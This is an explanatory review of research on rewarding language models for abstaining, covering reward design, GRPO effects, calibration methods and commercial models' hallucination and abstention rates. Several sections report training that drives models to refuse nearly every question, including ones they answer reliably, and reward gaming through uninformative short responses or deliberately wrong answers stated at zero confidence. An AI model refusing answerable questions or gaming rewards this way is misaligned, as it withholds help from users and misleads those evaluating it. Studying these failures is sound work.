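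Wei and colleagues also ran several rounds of preference optimization. For questions missed in all 256 samples, the training pairs ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer. Even so, abstention did not rise steadily. Llama's average abstention rate with documents was 7.9% after the initial training and 7.0%, 8.7%, 24.0% and 16.4% after the next four rounds. In the last round, wrong answers rose by 11 points and accuracy fell by 3.5 points.

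### Adjusting the reward to each question

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, argue that a fixed reward for abstention ignores how hard each question is. Their method estimates the difficulty from the responses that GRPO has already sampled. If a group contains n_c correct and n_w wrong answers, the observed success rate is

p̂ = n_c / (n_c + n_w)

After GRPO computes the advantages, the method adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the fraction of non-abstaining answers that are correct. In a group of eight with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the ordinary ternary reward gives each abstention an advantage of +0.71. Since p̂ is 1/6, the method adds 0.67, for a total of about +1.37. With five correct answers and one wrong one, the total is about −1.37.

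The first version included the adjustment in the reward. On hard questions, this raised the group's average reward, which weakened the training signal for the rare correct answers. Average accuracy fell by 0.76 points. Adding the adjustment afterwards leaves the advantages of right and wrong answers unchanged.

Under the ternary reward, an abstention already gets a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber right ones and a negative advantage when they don't. The term added by the adjustment always has the same sign, so it strengthens the existing push without moving the 50% threshold.

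On AbstentionBench, the method had a higher F1 score than the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets (F1 combines abstention precision and recall). That is little better than an even split, and it comes from a single training run. Adding 30% of the adjustment gave worse results than adding none, half or all of it, which suggests that chance differences between runs may be as large as the method's effect.

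As one baseline, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the models only on correct responses. Qwen3-8B trained this way had the lowest abstention recall of the five methods on all six datasets they report in detail, often by a wide margin. On questions with false premises, its recall was 70.5%, compared with 88% to 90% for the other methods. Llama showed no such pattern. The results table doesn't include the untrained models, so we can't tell from it whether the filter lowered recall or the other methods raised it.

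### Penalizing only false claims

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives a response a reward of 0 if anything in it contradicts retrieved documents, and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a correct answer.

The threshold formula implies that a model under this reward should answer only when it is certain. A second term in the training objective prevents that by penalizing the model for moving away from its original behavior. In theory, the best balance between the reward and this penalty multiplies the probability of every response with a reward of 1 by the same factor, so right answers and abstentions keep their original ratio and wrong answers nearly disappear. On the half-known questions in the 1,000-question example, where 25% of responses are right and 30% are abstentions, the model would answer correctly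 45% of the time and abstain 55%. On the unknown questions, it would abstain about 97% of the time.

A developer could use the same criterion to filter fine-tuning data. Keeping every sample that isn't wrong would leave 2,996 of the 4,000 samples in the example, and 29% of those would be abstentions. But this filter doesn't discourage a model from abstaining on questions it could answer.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on real users' requests, then tested it on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA. Right answers also fell, by about 2 points on PopQA and 5 points on GPQA. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was slightly higher than before training, so the training had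 not removed the model's knowledge.

In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (from 8.8 to 8.6). But when the penalty for moving away from the original model was too weak, training produced very short, uninformative responses, because a response that states almost nothing is rarely contradicted.

### Why the same reward gives different results

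*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tried several rewards for abstaining on two small models. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer −1. The test was MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3-4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
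| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The neutral reward that worked best for Wei and colleagues made Granite abstain on 78% of the questions and Qwen on only 16%. The threshold formula could explain this difference. Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen 67.5%. A model that can't tell easy questions from hard ones should abstain on all of them once the threshold exceeds its average accuracy. The threshold passes Granite's accuracy between rewards of −0.25 and 0, where Granite's abstention rate jumps. Qwen's accuracy is above every threshold in the table. The test had only around 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 78% and 16% is too large to be chance.

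Abstention rewards had no effect when the model almost never abstained before training. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained 0.03% of the time before training and never after it. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers, before starting reinforcement learning. This raised abstention to 39%, but accuracy was 35%, compared with 66% for reinforcement learning alone, and wrong answers fell only from 34% to 26%. If the model trained with reinforcement learning alone had abstained at random, it could have cut wrong answers by as much while losing fewer correct ones.

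Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, rewarded abstention only on unanswerable questions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on TimeQA, whose questions ask what was true at a particular time according to a document. A fully correct answer earned 2, a justified "No Answer" earned 1, and a wrong answer or an unjustified abstention earned 0. On the easier questions, the model recognized more of the unanswerable ones than a supervised fine-tuned version did. On the harder questions, it mostly stopped abstaining.

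How often the model abstained depended heavily on the proportion of unanswerable questions. At 12.4%, the proportion in the original data, the model largely ignored the option to abstain, and at 50% it always abstained. These rewards make both outcomes likely for a model that can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. At 12.4%, always answering earns more reward than always abstaining if the model gets more than about 7% of the answerable questions right. At 50%, it has to get more than half of the answerable questions right.

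The abstention also did not carry over to another test. On SQuAD v2, a reading test without time-dependent questions, the original model abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions. After reinforcement learning on the easier TimeQA questions, it abstained on 11. Its abstentions on answerable questions, which had been far too frequent, fell from 1,047 to 4. The *TruthRL* models kept abstaining on new test sets. One difference is that their reward penalized every wrong answer, while the TimeQA reward gave a wrong answer the same zero as an unjustified abstention. The TimeQA model was also much smaller.

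### The price in accuracy

A change that loses some right answers but avoids some wrong ones is worthwhile if a wrong answer does enough harm. The break-even penalty for a wrong answer is the number of right answers lost divided by the number of wrong answers avoided. The table shows this calculation for several of the results above, with answers lost and avoided measured in percentage points of all questions.

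| Comparison | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei: Llama 8B with documents, binary to ternary reward | 7.8 | 28.9 | 0.27 |
| Wei: Qwen 7B without documents, binary to ternary reward | 10.0 | 57.7 | 0.17 |
| Wei: Llama 8B on CRAG, abstention reward 0 to 0.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Chen: Qwen3-8B on GPQA, before and after training | 4.6 | 21.7 | 0.21 |
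| Jha: Qwen3-4B, abstention reward −0.5 to 0.3 | 12.6 | 29.0 | 0.43 |
| Jha: Granite on mathematics, adding abstention fine-tuning | 31 | 8 | 3.9 |

Moving from no penalty to a moderate one loses few correct answers for each wrong answer it prevents. Anyone who considers a wrong answer at least a third as bad as a right answer is good should prefer the ternary reward in the first two rows. Further increases lose more correct answers for each wrong one prevented, because the model has already stopped making its worst guesses and starts to withhold answers that are often right.

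A developer may get more answers and a lower error rate by leaving the answering model unchanged and training a separate selector to decide which answers to release. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with such a selector, a small add-on trained to predict whether an answer from Qwen3-14B is right. On TriviaQA, the best of four reinforcement-learning variants answered 27.6% of the questions, and 22.1% of those answers were wrong. The selector released answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those were wrong. Three training runs for the selector took about 2 hours in total, while the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 24 hours.

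The reinforcement learning used only 504 questions, so a longer run might have done better. Results also varied widely between runs of the same variant. In an earlier phase with three models and two test sets, rewards with a penalty beat the binary reward in all six comparisons, but in five of them the model trained with a penalty still scored below zero, which is worse than always abstaining. The selector also scored below zero when the researchers moved it to Natural Questions without recalibrating it.

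### Who should set the penalty?

A fixed penalty treats mistakes as equally harmful in every use of the model, although a wrong drug dose can kill and a wrong answer in a pub quiz does little harm. Kalai and colleagues note that the ideal penalty would reflect likely real-world harm, which differs between problems, applications and groups of users. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the instructions, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses 9 points. A model that answered exactly when its chance of being right exceeded the stated figure would be the best choice at every threshold.

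Terven and colleagues trained models to follow such instructions, with little success. When the stated threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of TriviaQA questions the models answered fell by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points in a control whose reward ignored the threshold. One obstacle is that when every response in a group is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards equally and leaves the advantages unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports the first successful training of a single model to follow different targets, using rewards designed to preserve the signal that distinguishes those targets.

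The other option is to have the model answer every question and report its confidence, and to set the threshold for abstaining only when the system is deployed. Che and colleagues recommend this partly because a model that can earn reward by abstaining may learn to refuse everything. This approach also lets a hospital and a quiz app use the same model with different thresholds, provided someone checks the model's confidence on the kinds of questions each will ask.

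## Why can rewarding abstention produce a model that refuses everything?

Under a scoring rule that rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and gives abstentions zero, a model that abstains on every question avoids all penalties but earns no points. A model that knows some of the answers could score higher by giving them. Training still sometimes leads such a model to abstain on almost every question, even those it could reliably answer correctly. It then answers too rarely to learn that some of its answers would be rewarded.

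### Abstaining before finding the right answers

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions with GRPO and the ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1. Abstention rose quickly in the first steps while accuracy fell. At a batch size of 64, the smallest they tried, the model soon abstained on everything. Every response in a group then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

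To trace the cause, Gao and colleagues had Llama and Qwen2.5-7B answer each question eight times. Each group of eight responses provides a training signal about abstaining only if it contains both abstentions and other responses, and most of these mixed groups had wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer. With six wrong answers and two abstentions, GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. Because GRPO rescales the rewards, reducing the abstention reward doesn't weaken this push toward abstaining as long as a wrong answer still earns less. They call this the "abstention trap".

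Their method, KARL, sets rewards according to whether any response in the group is correct. If at least one is, correct answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers −1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use KARL's reward and the other half use a binary reward, which gives no training signal when a group has no correct answer. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward.

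| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

The new reward has little effect by itself. After GRPO's rescaling, it differs from the ternary reward only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. When Gao and colleagues used it throughout training, Llama got 36.0% right and 14.0% wrong, close to the ternary result. Most of KARL's gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from the binary-reward questions in the first stage.

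KARL gave more right answers than the ternary reward, but also more wrong ones. For Llama, it added 7.8 points of right answers and 5.2 points of wrong ones. For Qwen, it added 14.4 points of right answers and 19.1 points of wrong ones, so the ternary reward is better for Qwen if a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models because their reliability score gives little credit to a model that abstains on most questions.

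When all the first-stage questions used the binary reward, Llama stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. Llama also almost stopped abstaining when the researchers trained only on questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time. It ended with 0.5% abstentions and 51.0% wrong answers. A correctness filter shifts a dataset toward such questions because it removes mostly the ones a model fails.

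### How the gate closes

Che and colleagues proved in August 2026 that a model can stop answering even without GRPO's rescaling. Their starting point is a model that first decides whether to answer, with probability

s(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

where v is a number that training adjusts. A large positive v means that the model nearly always answers, and a large negative v means that it nearly always abstains. If an answer has probability q of being right and a wrong answer costs L, answering earns m = (1 + L)q − L on average. Abstaining earns 0, so the expected reward is s(v) · m.

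Training changes v in proportion to the slope of this reward, which is s′(v) · m. The factor s′(v) equals s(v)(1 − s(v)), so the updates shrink toward zero as the model approaches refusing every question. The factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time.

Developers commonly add a penalty, based on the KL divergence, for moving away from the original model. It should pull a silent model back towards answering. But its slope contains the same factor, so the total push on v is

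s′(v) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the original value of v and β is the weight of the penalty. The pull back fades together with the reward signal. The two forces do balance eventually, but in one of Che and colleagues' examples, with β = 0.01, the model would by then answer about once in ten trillion times.

The collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question must lose points on average.
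- The questions must share a bounded readout, meaning that the model decides whether to answer all of them through the same few parameters and a confidence signal with a limited range.
- Abstention must be a discrete action that the model can choose instead of answering.

The model refuses questions worth answering because all questions share a readout, so losses on hard questions also push down the answer rate on easy ones. If each question had its own v, training would settle close to the right decision for each one.

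In the 1,000-question example, suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5. The average reward for answering is then 0.56 on a known question, −2.52 on a half-known one and −4.23 on an unknown one. The best policy answers only the known questions, for a mean reward of 0.28 over the whole set. Answering everything gives −1.32. If a single shared v set the answer rate for all questions, the mean reward would be −1.19 at a 90% answer rate, −0.13 at 10% and −0.01 at 1%. A developer watching the reward would see steady improvement while the model stopped answering. With a penalty of 1, answering everything would give +0.16, and training would raise the shared answer rate instead.

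Che and colleagues proved that under their conditions the average loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. A real model can vary its answer rate by learning to answer more often when its confidence signal is high. But if the signal is bounded, the model has to put a very large weight on it, and that weight grows only with the logarithm of training time. The model can recover, but perhaps long after a developer would have stopped training.

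### What group normalization does to the penalty

GRPO adds the problem described earlier: when answers are rare, the size of the penalty has no effect, so with a penalty of 4.5 the threshold for answering falls from 82% to 50%. To see why, suppose a group of G responses contains one answer with reward r and G − 1 abstentions. The mean reward is r/G and the standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G, so the answer's advantage is

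(r − r/G) / (|r|√(G − 1)/G) = ±√(G − 1)

with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. The size of r cancels out, so the penalty has in effect become 1, whatever the developer chose.

On questions the model would get right 70% of the time, the two regimes push the answer rate in opposite directions. While answers are common, the penalty of 4.5 still has an effect, and training makes answers rarer. Once there is less than about one answer per group, training makes them more common again. The answer rate settles at around one per group, so it depends on the group size rather than on how much harm a mistake does.

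Some training systems discard groups whose rewards are all equal and sample replacements. Che and colleagues showed that this can't prevent the collapse. Replacing these groups makes each training step larger but uses proportionally more samples, so the reward's expected effect on the model per sampled response is unchanged.

### Experiments on language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using short factual questions. They built the training mixture to meet their first condition. The models answered correctly only 15% to 35% of the time on 80% of the questions, and at least 90% of the time on the other 20%. Each response had to begin with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing. They avoided GRPO's rescaling, so it can't have caused the result.

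On 500 separate questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model knew well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000, it was at most 0.00002. The model still had the knowledge, since it was right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer.

The researchers identified the cause with a control experiment. They removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, and the median stayed at 1.000. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was zero and the KL penalty gradient was almost zero, as the theory predicts.

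The 7-billion-parameter model, trained once, also collapsed within ten steps. It answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. By the end, its median probability of answering was back at 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so it still left unanswered some questions it could have answered correctly.

Che and colleagues extended their proof from a single gate to whole responses, but only for models that write answers and refusals with separate parameters. The proof doesn't cover ordinary Transformers, the design behind most language models, because they use the same parameters for both. The Qwen models are ordinary Transformers and collapsed anyway, but in experiments that forced a choice at the first token. Nobody has tested whether refusals in free text behave the same way. The experiments also used only one model family, and the proof leaves out several standard features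 of training software, such as limits on the size of each update.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports a separate test on GSM8K. Its 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got 70.1% of the training problems right, so answering breaks even when the penalty for wrong answers is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. Both runs with a penalty of about 9 ended in near-total abstention, while a single run with a penalty of about 2.9 kept answering, even though answering lost points at first.

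Bottman and Oblomkov explain that training improves the answers while also making them rarer, and the model recovers if its answers become accurate enough before they disappear. They tested this on logic problems where one verdict was always rewarded and the other was rewarded only with valid supporting work. In a control version, that work was rewarded at random, at the model's initial success rate, so better work earned no extra reward. Among nine pairs of runs that started below break-even, five with the real checker recovered and two were undecided, while all nine with random rewards collapsed. Bottman and Oblomkov did not run this control on the abstention task.

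They recommend rewarding attempts generously at first and reducing the reward once the model has improved. For abstention, this would mean starting with a small penalty for mistakes and raising it later. KARL's first stage is similar, since it scores a wrong answer no lower than an abstention on half of its questions.

### Why other ternary rewards worked

*TruthRL* and the work by Pan and colleagues rewarded abstention without producing a model that refused everything. Both used a penalty of 1, which GRPO could not distort. Che and colleagues add that answering everything may not lose points when the training data is curated or includes retrieved documents.

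The published figures partly support this. With documents, about 53% of the answers Llama gave on *TruthRL*'s main test before training were right, just above the break-even point of 50%. On Natural Questions, where Gao and colleagues saw the collapse, only about 41% of the same model's answers were right. But in *TruthRL*'s results without documents, only about 38% of Llama's answers were right before training, and it still answered about half of the questions after ternary training. Low accuracy seems to make a collapse possible but not certain. Batch size and the length of training also matter.

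### Answer every question and report a confidence

Developers can avoid the gate by leaving abstention to a confidence threshold in the finished system. The model then always produces an output to score during training, so it can't avoid the training signal by abstaining.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models this way with a method called RLCR. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

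y − (c − y)²

The second term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score by stating its true probability of being right. If that probability is p, stating it earns p² on average, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Some other proper scoring rules can still favor this strategy when the correctness term is included. With a logarithmic score plus the correctness term, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right scores −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores 0.

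Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The table compares RLCR with an ordinary correctness reward, and with a separate classifier trained to predict which answers were right from the model trained with that ordinary reward.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | Six other tests: accuracy | Six other tests: calibration error | Six other tests: AUROC |
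|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, RLCR made that confidence useful and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On mathematics, RLCR cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The separate classifier matched RLCR's calibration error and ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67.

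RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward. Adding the analysis to the ordinary model lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis reached 0.09.

A calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large. The model sometimes gave contradictory answers high confidence levels that added up to more than 100%. A developer who released only answers with at least 80% confidence on such tests could not assume that 80% of them would be right.

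Che and colleagues recommend a similar reward but give correctness more weight than the Brier term. With equal weights, the average reward, p², barely changes when p is near zero, so a model that is nearly always wrong gains almost no reward from a small improvement. They gave correctness a weight of 2 and read the model's confidence from its internal activations rather than its text. At a threshold of 82%, their 1.5-billion-parameter model at first released answers to only 47% of the questions it could reliably answer correctly. Training raised this to about 80%, and the 7-billion-parameter model reached 98%.

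### Training for accuracy and selecting afterwards

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves confidence out of the model's training too. Its method, TAPS, uses GRPO to reward only correct answers. A separate estimator then scores each answer, and the user sees only answers whose scores pass a threshold. One estimator is a probe of the model's activations, trained on answers labeled right or wrong.

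A model can get a low error rate just by answering very few questions. To compare methods fairly, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that TAPS answered the same share of questions as each competing method. The table gives the percentage of released answers that were wrong, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions.

| Method trained to abstain | Its error rate | Original model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
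|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| *TruthRL*, neutral abstention reward | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO, with rewards that adapt during training | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS has a small advantage over *TruthRL*. Across three versions of the reward, TAPS had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. Nearly all of that advantage came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model. On the other two models, *TruthRL* was slightly better.

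Zhang and colleagues also examined why *TruthRL* beat selection applied to the original model. The original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which *TruthRL* abstained. For an estimator that measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, the figure was 84.6%. *TruthRL*'s advantage over this estimator therefore came from better answers rather than better choices about when to abstain.

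TAPS also gives developers more control, because they can change how many questions the system answers by moving its threshold, without retraining. In eight of nine settings, changing the abstention reward in *TruthRL* from −0.5 to 0.5 changed the share of answered questions by less than 5 percentage points. The original *TruthRL* experiments found a much larger effect over the same range, so the reward seems to be an unreliable way to set the abstention rate.

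### Keep the wrong answers

A correctness filter removes the wrong answers that a confidence estimator needs for training. When only correct answers remain, the best-fitting confidence is 100%, as the earlier derivation showed. The filter also removes every answer to most of the questions the model doesn't know, even though examples of failure are most needed there.

RLCR training includes wrong answers because the model keeps generating them. Saving only the correct responses for the next model, as in the DeepSeek-R1 recipe, removes them. The developer should therefore store every question and response with the checker's verdict. The next model can still learn to answer from the correct responses alone, while the wrong ones are used only to train its confidence, as in EpiCaR.

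Terven and colleagues trained their selector on only 8,000 records. They sampled four answers to each of 2,000 questions, labeled each answer right or wrong, and trained the selector to predict the label. On TriviaQA, a threshold on the original model's own confidence, calibrated on separate questions, released answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector released about 50% more answers, with a lower error rate.

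Some estimators, including the one that compares the meanings of sampled answers, can work without such labels, but a developer still needs labeled answers to find out what error rate a given threshold produces. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy training also often made the label-free estimators worse at separating Llama's right answers from its wrong ones, while a probe refitted to the trained model was less affected. The stored answers therefore have to include recent ones, because the newer model may make different mistakes from the earlier one.

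## Do current commercial models still abstain, and what does that reveal about their training?

The leading commercial models of late 2026 still abstain, but at very different rates. On a factual test that penalizes wrong answers, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon left more than a third of the questions without a full answer, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 left about a tenth. Neither rate shows whether a correctness filter removed abstentions from the training data, because later training can teach a model to abstain again. Most of the experiments so far used small open models whose training the researchers controlled. Commercial models go through more stages of training, few of which outsiders can inspect.

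### What the tests count as an abstention

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced this test for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a language model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partially correct or not attempted. Only "not attempted" counts as an abstention here.

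The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The threshold for answering is therefore 50%. The test also reports a "hallucination rate":

wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. It is usually much higher than the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview instead grade answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary. The "uncertain" grade could cover some hedged answers as well as abstentions. The net score is again correct minus incorrect. The model had no web search or other tools.

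### Google's models abstain more, Anthropic's less

The table combines published accuracies, net scores and hallucination rates with figures calculated from them. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56% | 39% | 5% | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
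| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Carbon, but about 24% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's. Carbon is the better choice of the two if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

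The hallucination rate of Google's models fell from 88% in the previous generation to 11%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports the 88% rate for Gemini 3 Pro, the same as for the two Gemini 2.5 models. The two versions of the test are not directly comparable, since version 1.1 left out questions that had become too easy. But the change in questions can hardly explain the fall, because removing questions that models get right has little effect on a rate calculated over the questions they fail, and Fable 5.1's results barely differ between the versions.

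Gemini 4 Argon has an even lower hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, so that score is at most 46. Argon therefore got at most about 49% of the questions right and abstained or gave a partial answer on roughly half or more. Its caution avoided wrong answers but did not result in a better net score than Carbon's.

Anthropic's models, by contrast, now abstain less often. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of the questions right, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Right and wrong answers therefore each rose by about 1.8 percentage points, which is why the net score stayed level. If the only change was that Fable 5.1 answered some questions Fable 5 had declined, about half of those extra answers were right.

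Anthropic found a similar pattern in its own tests. On questions it had to answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Mythos and Fable share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards, so the two sets of results probably reflect the same change.

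Opus 5 also abstained less often than Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported a hallucination rate of 50% for Opus 5, 14 points higher than for Opus 4.8. The net score still rose by 7 points, so Opus 5 gained more right answers than wrong ones.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a net score of 44, one point above Fable 5.1, on version 1 of an older leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. You can't tell how often a model abstains from its net score alone, because it could reach 44 with 72% right and 28% wrong, or with 50% right, 6% wrong and 44% abstained.

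OpenAI published its own figure for Astra's hallucination rate when it launched the model. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports, based on archived copies of the announcement, that the company first gave the rate as 4.2% and changed it to 2% within hours. It also changed the figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. These rates can be compared with Omniscience rates only if the denominators match. Carbon's wrong answers, for instance, make up about 5% of all questions, 7% of the answers it gave and 11% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

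### When a low hallucination rate is misleading

MiniCPM5-1B, a small open-weight model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the older leaderboard, at 1%. A model that knows very little can get a rate close to zero by declining to answer almost every question. By contrast, *Behold Mythos!* reported that Fable 5 ranked first on net score but only fifteenth on avoiding hallucinations.

The hallucination rate can get worse when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.1 learned the correct answer to every question it had declined or answered only in part on version 1.1. It would then be right on 78% of the questions and still wrong on 22%. Its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 100%, because all its remaining failures would be wrong answers.

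An earlier comparison shows that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they abstain and how often they are wrong. OpenAI's general-audience summary of the argument by Kalai and colleagues compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, which grades responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%.

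GPT-5-thinking-mini's error rate was 49 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, while its accuracy was only 2 points lower, though a ranking by accuracy would still put o4-mini first. If o4-mini had abstained as often as GPT-5-thinking-mini but at random, its accuracy would have fallen to about 12%. GPT-5-thinking-mini therefore seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have answered incorrectly, although the two models may also have learned different facts.

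### The Refusal Index

A model can abstain often but on the wrong questions. For example, two models might each get 60 of 100 questions right if they had to answer them all, and each decline 40 when allowed to abstain. The first declines 35 questions it would have got wrong and 5 it would have got right, which leaves 55 right answers and 5 wrong ones. The second declines at random, so it skips 16 questions it would have got wrong and 24 it would have got right, which leaves 36 right answers and 24 wrong ones.

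*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure of this difference called the Refusal Index. It is the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining each question and its probability of getting that question wrong when it answers. A value of 1 means the model is always more likely to decline a question it is more likely to get wrong, while 0 means its refusals are unrelated to what it knows.

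Testers can't observe these probabilities in a single run, so the researchers estimate the index in two passes. The model first answers with permission to decline. It then has to answer the questions it declined. The result is four counts: questions declined or not, each divided into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong. A statistical model treats the tendencies to decline and to fail as two normally distributed variables and finds the correlation ρ that best fits the counts. The index is then

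(6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2)

In the example above, the first model would score about 0.94 and the second 0.

The study covered 16 models from 2024 and 2025. In one experiment, the researchers gave five open models four system prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. Relative to their averages, the refusal rate varied about four times as much between prompts as the index did. The prompts thus changed how often a model declined much more than which questions it declined. The result was less clear for Gemma-3-12B, whose index varied more than twice as much as the group's did on average.

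Accuracy on SimpleQA explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index between models. The developer mattered more. The two Claude models scored highest, while all the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models scored lower than expected for their accuracy. The models tested were from older generations, so the ranking may no longer hold, especially for Gemini.

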